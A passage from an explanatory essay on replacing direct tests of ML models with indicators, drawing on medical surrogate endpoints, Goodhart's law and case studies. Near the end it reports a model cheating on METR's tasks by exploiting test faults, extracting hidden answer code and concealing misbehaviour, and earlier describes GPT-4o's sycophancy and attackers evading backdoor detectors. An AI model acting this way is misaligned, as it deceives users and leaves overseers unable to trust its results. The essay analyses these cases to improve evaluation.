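An improvement in accuracy or perplexity would not rule out other weaknesses. Lower exponents were associated with more privacy leakage in Preen and Smith's networks, and compressed models can keep their accuracy while many of their answers change. A developer who adjusts layers by their exponents would need to measure both privacy leakage and how many answers change.

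### Choosing training data by its effect on an indicator

Wang and Murfet steered the training of their small transformers by changing the data. The transformers could fit the original bracket sequences either by checking the nesting, as intended, or by only counting the brackets. Most of the 100 networks trained on the original data learned to count, so average accuracy on sequences that separate the two rules was 0.310.

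In theory, training favours the solution with the lower local learning coefficient, so Wang and Murfet estimated how giving more weight to each training sequence would change each solution's coefficient. They found that giving more weight to sequences that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end would raise the nesting solution's coefficient and barely change the counting solution's. When they added more of these sequences and trained 100 new networks, every network learned to count, and average accuracy fell to 0.004.

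Wang and Murfet also added sequences with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. They expected this to raise the coefficient of the counting solution, but the coefficients of both solutions fell, and the nesting solution's fell further. More networks learned the nesting rule, as they had wanted, and accuracy rose to 0.497.

Both rules give the same answer on every added sequence, so the labels could not have taught the model which rule to use. Wang and Murfet also measured the behaviour directly, so they could tell that the second intervention had worked even though the coefficient had not changed as planned. Adding sequences chosen by a simpler method would show whether the coefficient was needed to find useful ones.

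### An audit of scene factors

*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) used one measurement both to locate weaknesses and to decide what training should penalize. The method requires a program that can draw scenes and change one factor, such as the lighting, without changing the others.

In the main experiment, a small network learned to assign each pixel to an object type or the background. Sarkar trained it on 500 scenes that varied only in the objects' material. They all had a plain background, an eye-level camera and the same lighting, and nothing blocked the objects. Sarkar then audited the network on 400 scenes in which all six factors varied. For each factor, the audit groups the scenes by level, such as the three camera angles, and calculates

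F = variation in loss between groups / variation in loss within groups,

with an adjustment for the number of groups and scenes. An F near 1 means that the factor makes no detectable difference.

Background had by far the largest F. To correct the weaknesses, Sarkar added 100 scenes aimed at the problems the audit had found, and 200 pairs of scenes that differed in a single targeted factor. A penalty on the squared difference between the network's internal features for the two scenes in a pair encouraged the network to ignore that factor. A second audit gave these results:

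| Factor | F before | F after |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 89.8 | 9.8 |
| Direction of light | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Objects blocking one another | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| Material | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Intensity of light | 10.3 | 97.6 |
| Camera angle | 2.2 | 134.5 |

Sensitivity fell for the targeted factors but rose sharply for light intensity and camera angle, which Sarkar describes as untargeted. Sarkar calls this sensitivity transfer and suggests that it happens because the network has limited capacity. When the penalty stops the network from representing the background, the network may use the freed capacity for other irrelevant cues. The experiments do not test this hypothesis. Repeating the training with larger networks would test it, because they should show less transfer if limited capacity is the cause.

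A simpler explanation is possible because F is a ratio. If camera angle changes the loss by 0.01, that effect is hard to detect while background changes the loss by 0.1, but it becomes the largest effect once background no longer matters. The F values imply that camera angle explained about 1% of the variation in loss before the correction and 40% afterwards. But the network also made far fewer mistakes after the correction, as its mean overlap with the correct regions rose from 0.948 to 0.998, where 1 is perfect. Camera angle may therefore have affected the loss no more than before. Comparing the average loss at each angle before and after the correction would settle this.

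The published audit also covers only the network trained with both the new scenes and the penalty, so it cannot show which of the two caused the shift. The penalty did not improve overall performance. Training on the targeted scenes without the penalty gave an overlap of 0.9995, and adding 100 random scenes gave 1.000.

A second experiment, on recognizing simple shapes, had a similar result. Sarkar made horizontal position a perfect clue to the shape in the training data and included only 5 of 40 orientations. Accuracy on balanced images was 49.9%. It rose to 75.1% with the targeted data and the penalty, and to 79.0% with the targeted data alone. Adding the same number of random images instead raised it to 82.4%. Sarkar treats random images as an ideal reference because they come from a balanced collection, but a developer whose program can draw any combination of factors could also produce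 them.

The audit was also a poor guide to which problem was worst. Position had an F of only 2.1, while the size of the shape, which Sarkar had not made misleading, had an F of 5.8. This is probably because the training data had squares on the left and hearts on the right. Moving the shapes to the right makes squares harder to recognize and hearts easier, so the average loss changes little with position. Sarkar acknowledges that factors that interact this way may need a more complex analysis.

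The drawing program can distort the audit's results as well. When Sarkar used a program in which changing the drawing style also changed an object's size, the F for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1 and the F for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. A developer could then have blamed style for errors caused by size.

### Locating problems, choosing models and training on an indicator

An indicator only has to point to something worth checking to be useful for locating a problem. An F of 89.8 for background is a good reason to test the network on varied backgrounds and perhaps to add some to the training data. If the indicator is misleading, the developer has wasted a test, but the model is no worse.

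Using an indicator to choose among finished models requires more evidence, because the developer acts on its ranking. If ordinary training produced all the candidates, the developer can rely on evidence from similar models whose failures researchers have already measured. A misleading indicator can lead the developer to choose the worst candidate, but using it this way doesn't make any candidate worse.

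Training on an indicator can produce models unlike any of those researchers used to check it. In Wen and colleagues' network with biases, gradient descent with weight decay found a solution that generalized better, and only the search for flatness led to the much worse one. A strong correlation among ordinary models is therefore not enough to justify using an indicator as a training objective. This problem is often summarized as Goodhart's law. To test the objective, a developer needs to train models with and without it, using the same data and computation, and compare them on direct evaluations.

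Those evaluations should include failures that the objective does not target, such as errors at unusual camera angles in a network trained to ignore the background. After such training, the indicator's value is no longer independent evidence. Low sharpness in a network trained with SAM shows that the optimization worked, but the developer still has to measure whether the network makes fewer mistakes.

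## Replacing direct tests with indicators

A developer who trains on an indicator still has to test the resulting model directly. Direct tests require suitable data, time and sometimes a lot of computation, so a developer may be tempted to rely on the indicator instead. Preen and Smith's privacy attack, for example, required 64 extra models, whereas computing a power-law exponent requires only the finished weights. Developers can also get a result sooner from an indicator, and they don't have to foresee a failure before computing one.

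Researchers learn what an indicator's value means by comparing it with failures they have already measured. They can show that an indicator predicts errors on pixelated images or detects planted backdoors, but they can't check it against a failure that nobody has measured, which leaves a gap in the argument about unforeseen failures. An indicator that works on known failures may also work on unforeseen ones, but D'Amour and colleagues found that different stress tests ranked the same language models in different orders, so success on one failure is weak evidence about another.

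Replacing direct tests with indicators saves money and time. Medical researchers have used substitute measures for the same reasons and have a long record of what can go wrong.

### Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of the outcome of interest in a clinical trial. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, notes that replacing a rare or distant outcome with a more frequent or earlier one can make a trial smaller and shorter, which may determine whether it is feasible.

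One surrogate was the number of extra heartbeats after a heart attack, which can cause them by damaging the heart's electrical system. As *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains, these beats can develop into ventricular fibrillation, a disordered rhythm that is often fatal. A drug that suppressed them therefore seemed likely to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested encainide and flecainide in patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress. Doctors randomly assigned 755 patients to one of the drugs and 743 to a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 on the placebo (3.5%) had died, according to Journal Watch (1991). At the placebo rate, about 37 fewer patients on the drugs would have died.

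Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused two-thirds of all deaths in the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the risk of death from arrhythmia was 3.6 times as high on the drugs as on placebo (95% interval 1.7 to 7.9). *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that a second trial, of a third drug, also ended early because more patients died on the drug than on placebo.

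A doctor who monitored only the extra beats would have counted the treatment as a success. Extra beats can be a sign of danger in untreated patients even if the drugs that remove them add a greater danger. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* also argues that doctors later applied the trial's result too broadly, to heart conditions that the trial had not covered. Evidence for or against a surrogate comes from particular patients and treatments.

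### Prentice's criteria

Prentice proposed a strict definition of a surrogate. A test of whether the treatment has no effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it has no effect on the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* breaks his approach down into four criteria:

1. The treatment affects the true outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
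3. The true outcome depends on the surrogate.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the true outcome does not depend on the treatment.

The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet. If it had held in CAST, and fewer extra beats had meant fewer deaths, the patients on the drugs would have had a lower death rate. Their death rate was higher, so the drugs must have affected survival in some other way.

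Whether a measurement meets the criteria depends on which treatments a trial compares. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease when a trial compares two blood pressure drugs, but probably not when it compares drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, smoking records might be enough to compare educational programmes aimed at preventing lung cancer, but would be useless for comparing drugs meant to prevent it.

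Prentice's example of breast cancer screening shows how demanding the fourth criterion is. Suppose researchers want to use a diagnosis of advanced cancer as a surrogate for death from breast cancer. The death rate must then be the same with and without screening, both among women who have the diagnosis and among women who don't. For women without the diagnosis, this requires "advanced" to include nearly every dangerous cancer. But if the definition is very broad, screening may find some of the cancers it includes early enough to improve survival. The death rate among women with the diagnosis would then depend on screening, and the criterion would fail.

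Prentice was somewhat pessimistic about finding surrogates that meet his criteria. He cites a large trial that improved patients' blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking habits without producing the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. Later authors have criticized the criteria as too strict. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the main requirement very high and probably unrealistic, and *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* considers the definition sound but impractical for most trials. Molenberghs (2002) finds the criteria hard to verify.

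### From drugs to training methods

For a neural network, the treatment is the training method, the surrogate is the indicator and the true outcome is the hidden weakness. The fourth criterion becomes

P(failure | indicator, training method) = P(failure | indicator).

Once a developer knows the indicator's value, the training method should provide no further information about the risk of failure.

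Suppose a developer trains 100 models with an ordinary recipe. Fifty are sharp, and 20% of these fail a stress test. The other 50 are flat, and 10% of these fail, so the overall failure rate is 15%. A new recipe then makes every model flat. If flat models still fail 10% of the time, the overall failure rate will fall to 10%. But if 25% of the flat models from the new recipe fail, the recipe has made failures more common even though the indicator has improved.

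A model can improve on an indicator while the weakness it is meant to detect gets worse. In Wen and colleagues' experiments on networks with biases, sharpness-aware minimization found a much flatter solution that generalized much worse. A new method can also reduce one weakness and increase another, as may have happened when Sarkar's network became less sensitive to the background and more sensitive to the camera angle.

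The third criterion can also fail. High stable rank was associated with high privacy risk on one of Preen and Smith's datasets and with low risk on the other. Ranking by feature geometry put the worse ViT-H/14 weights ahead on seven of nine datasets.

Developers can check the fourth criterion more easily than doctors can, because they can train many models by each method, test them all, and compare the failure rates of models that have the same indicator value but come from different methods. This check requires direct tests of models from each method, so the indicator doesn't reduce testing when a method is new, but it can do so later if the developer uses similar methods. Prentice hopes for something similar in medicine, where a surrogate that works for one mammography programme might also work for related ones.

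A surrogate that meets Prentice's definition can show that a training method changes the failure rate, but not necessarily by how much, because Prentice deliberately required only a qualitative link.

The fourth criterion doesn't restrict a developer choosing among models trained with the same method, such as copies with different random seeds. The indicator then only has to predict failure well enough to be worth using.

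### Goodhart's law

An indicator that predicts failure well can stop doing so once people act on it. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

The simplest problem with indicators occurs when a developer selects the models with the best scores. Each score is the model's true quality plus some error, and the highest scores tend to have errors in the model's favour. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model with a score of 4 then has an expected quality of 2. Choosing by score is still better than choosing at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares selecting by score to picking basketball players by height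 alone, and describes the problem as the easiest of its kind to correct, because Bayes' rule shows how much to lower the estimate of quality.

The correction assumes that very large errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect is weak when errors are normally distributed. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in quality, then among the top scorers, models with higher scores can be worse.

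A software bug can have a similar effect. Suppose that for one model in 1,000 the program returns a score of 100 regardless of the model's quality. A developer who takes the best-scoring of ten models will rarely encounter the bug, and the chosen model will be about 1.1 standard deviations better than average. A developer who chooses from 10,000 models does worse, because the top scores will almost certainly come from the bug and the chosen model will be no better than average.

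Optimization can also push a model outside the range in which anyone has checked the indicator. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so the usual relation between measured wind and damage no longer holds. *SETOL* predicts that better models have smaller power-law exponents only when the exponent is between 2 and 6, so the prediction would not apply if a training method pushed the exponent down to 1.5. A developer can guard against this by recording the range of indicator values in the models used to check the indicator and treating values outside it as untested.

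A third problem arises when the developer changes something that does not cause the outcome. A teacher who alters pupils' grades does not improve their learning. Similarly, rescaling a network's weights can lower its sharpness without changing any of its answers.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a less obvious example. A reward model scores another model's answers, usually to imitate human preferences. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to favour length. Selecting answers by its score will then produce longer answers that are no better.

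Finally, someone with different aims may deliberately manipulate the indicator. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A company could rescale a network before an audit, and an attacker could keep altering a backdoored model until it passed a public detector. Keeping the detector secret might help for a while. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says its models were not capable enough to manipulate their scores strategically, but warns that later systems might be.

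### One indicator and 1,000 models

How much an indicator helps depends on what people do with its result. In the first section's example of 1,000 models, an indicator flagged 9 of the 10 with a backdoor and 99 of the 990 without one, or 108 in total. Its sensitivity (the share of flawed models it flags) and specificity (the share of sound models it clears) were both 90%.

The table compares several ways to use the result, on the assumption that a direct test is always correct and that the user rejects any model that fails one.

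| Procedure | Direct tests | Flawed models accepted | Sound models rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every model | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Reject every flagged model | 0 | 1 | 99 |
| Test the flagged models | 108 | 1 | 0 |
| Test 108 models at random | 108 | about 9 | 0 |
| Test every model | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Rejecting every model the indicator flags removes nine flawed models but also 99 sound ones, or 11 for each flawed model. This might be acceptable if the models are interchangeable copies and the user needs only one. It would be a poor way to treat 1,000 companies that had each submitted a model for approval.

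Used as a filter, the indicator finds the same nine flawed models without rejecting any sound ones. It takes an average of 12 direct tests to find each flaw, compared with about 100 for random testing. One of the 892 models that the indicator cleared is also flawed. If each test costs $1,000, finding that model would cost up to $892,000. The expense could be worthwhile if the models control medical equipment, but probably not if they sort holiday photographs.

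Direct tests may also miss flaws. If they detect 80% of backdoors and their errors are unrelated to the indicator's, using the filter before testing finds an average of 7.2 of the 10 flawed models, compared with 8 when every model is tested. Most of the misses come from the direct tests, so the filter adds an average of only 0.8.

The more serious risk is that the indicator's sensitivity drops without anyone noticing. If attackers learned to avoid it and its sensitivity fell to 50%, it would flag 5 flawed models and 99 sound ones. Total alarms would fall only from 108 to 104. Direct tests of the flagged models would find fewer backdoors, but this could equally mean that fewer models had them.

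To tell these explanations apart, the user has to directly test some of the models that the indicator cleared. The sample has to be fairly large. With 5 flawed models among the 896 cleared ones, testing a random 100 would find at least one of them only about 45% of the time.

### Good metrics and a sycophantic model

Companies that run AI services also use convenient measures instead of directly testing the behaviour they care about. Their published accounts cover benchmarks and user ratings rather than sharpness or weight spectra, but they still show how such substitutes can fail in practice.

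In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. Most of the evaluations before release looked good, and users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to some users and compares the results with the old one. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users.

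The rollout finished on 25 April. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

User ratings may have contributed to both the model's sycophancy and the decision to release the update. The update added a training reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and OpenAI thinks this helped weaken another reward that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's A/B tests also used measures such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences. If training had taught the model to please users at the expense of honest advice, a test of whether users were pleased could not have revealed the problem.

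OpenAI now says it will block a release because of testers' concerns or indirect measurements, even when A/B tests look good. This case supports taking such concerns seriously, but it doesn't show how often they are right. To judge that, one would also need to know how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI's explanation of the cause is also an early assessment, based on information outsiders cannot check.

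### Degraded answers that evaluations missed

Between August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made its Claude models give worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says that the company's evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. Another fault occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

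At its original rate, the routing fault would have been hard to detect with a benchmark. Even if every misrouted request had produced a wrong answer, the model would have lost about eight correct answers on a test of 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The standard deviation of the score on such a test is about 13 correct answers for a model with 80% accuracy. The effect on scores was even smaller because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

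Even so, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A low error rate can affect many people. At a constant 0.8%, someone who sent 45 unrelated requests would have about a 30% chance of at least one error. In practice the rate varied, and follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had much worse service than others.

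None of the three faults came from the models' weights, so an indicator computed from the weights would have missed them all. Anthropic's planned remedies include making its evaluations more sensitive and running them continuously on the systems that serve users.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three product changes that made Claude Code perform worse. One was an instruction to keep answers short, which had passed several weeks of internal testing. After users complained in 2026, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. A direct test could detect the problem, but Anthropic had not included it in the original set, so the first sign came from user complaints.

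### Chest X-rays during COVID-19

Hospitals often can't measure a model's accuracy promptly, because reliable diagnoses may take weeks or be expensive to obtain. They can instead monitor data drift, a change in the distribution of the images a model receives. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examines 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 reached a hospital system in Ontario, Canada.

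One study followed a classifier for 14 pathologies and measured its performance by the average AUC for separating images with a given pathology from images without it. The study also used statistical tests for drift that needed no diagnoses. One test compared compressed versions of recent and older images, another compared the classifier's outputs on those images, and a third combined the two comparisons.

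The average AUC stayed fairly stable when the first wave of COVID-19 arrived, while the combined test detected a change after a delay. The AUC alone would not have revealed that the patients had changed. But if someone had taken the test result as evidence of lower accuracy, they might have withdrawn a classifier that still worked as well as before on the 14 pathologies. Neither measure shows how the classifier handled a disease outside its categories, whose X-rays it might have classified as normal.

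*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* describes a similar case. A hospital's prediction tool had no COVID-19 cases in its training data. When its patients included 328 such cases, it still had an AUC of 0.78, within the range of its original validations. A change in the patients does not necessarily make a model less accurate.

Kore and colleagues recommend retesting the model when drift is detected. A hospital would then pay for new diagnoses only after detecting a change, much as a user of the backdoor indicator would directly test only the flagged models.

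Such an alarm can still be unreliable. In experiments where Kore and colleagues artificially changed the mix of patients, the combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected increases in inpatients or in patients aged 65 and over only when they reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. With samples of 500 X-rays, the test never found a significant increase in the proportion of men. Once the increase reached 40%, it did so with samples of 4,000, which a small provider might need months to collect.

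Repeated testing also creates false alarms, and Kore and colleagues did not correct their p-values for this. A hospital that ran the test daily with a threshold of 0.05 would expect about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changed, though many would fall close together if successive tests used some of the same images.

### Direct tests can be wrong too

Direct tests are not always reliable, which weakens the case against replacing them with indicators. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to switch from that popular programming test to another, SWE-bench Pro. In SWE-bench Pro, a model has to add a feature to existing software, and its solution counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. The best models' scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

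OpenAI then audited those tasks and withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some hidden tests require details missing from the instructions, so they reject correct solutions. Others check so little that incomplete solutions pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the software's edit history.

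The top score of 80.3% is suspiciously high. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%, so the top model must have passed at least about 75 broken tasks. It may have passed some with incomplete work and others by guessing or remembering details missing from the instructions.

The audit also used a filter, an automated program that flagged 286 tasks for OpenAI to review in more detail. AI agents with a human supervisor judged 200 of these tasks to be broken, while software engineers judged 249 broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same detail, so nobody knows how many flaws the filter missed, and the true share of broken tasks could be higher. OpenAI also sells models that compete on this test, which is a reason to want an independent audit.

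A direct test can also give very different results depending on how testers score it. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the tests or using forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

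| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, which is reasonable for measuring how much honest work a model can do. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it properly, so this rule may underestimate its ability. The larger estimates are also extrapolations, since the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

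Without a reliable measurement, METR turned to indirect evidence. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI could detect and report the model's cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour. One reason is that OpenAI does not train its models to make their written reasoning look better, because such training would pressure them to hide their intentions. METR says it might become more worried if later models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in the measured rate of misbehaviour is therefore hard to interpret if developers have trained their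 models against the monitoring that measures it.

Flaws in direct tests do not justify replacing them with indicators, because researchers use direct tests to check whether an indicator works. An indicator that perfectly predicted scores on SWE-bench Pro would also predict failures caused by broken tasks. Engineers found those tasks by reading the instructions and the hidden tests, and METR identified cheating by examining what the model had done. A sharpness value or a power-law exponent does not record individual mistakes, so a developer with only that number is unlikely to discover that it is misleading.
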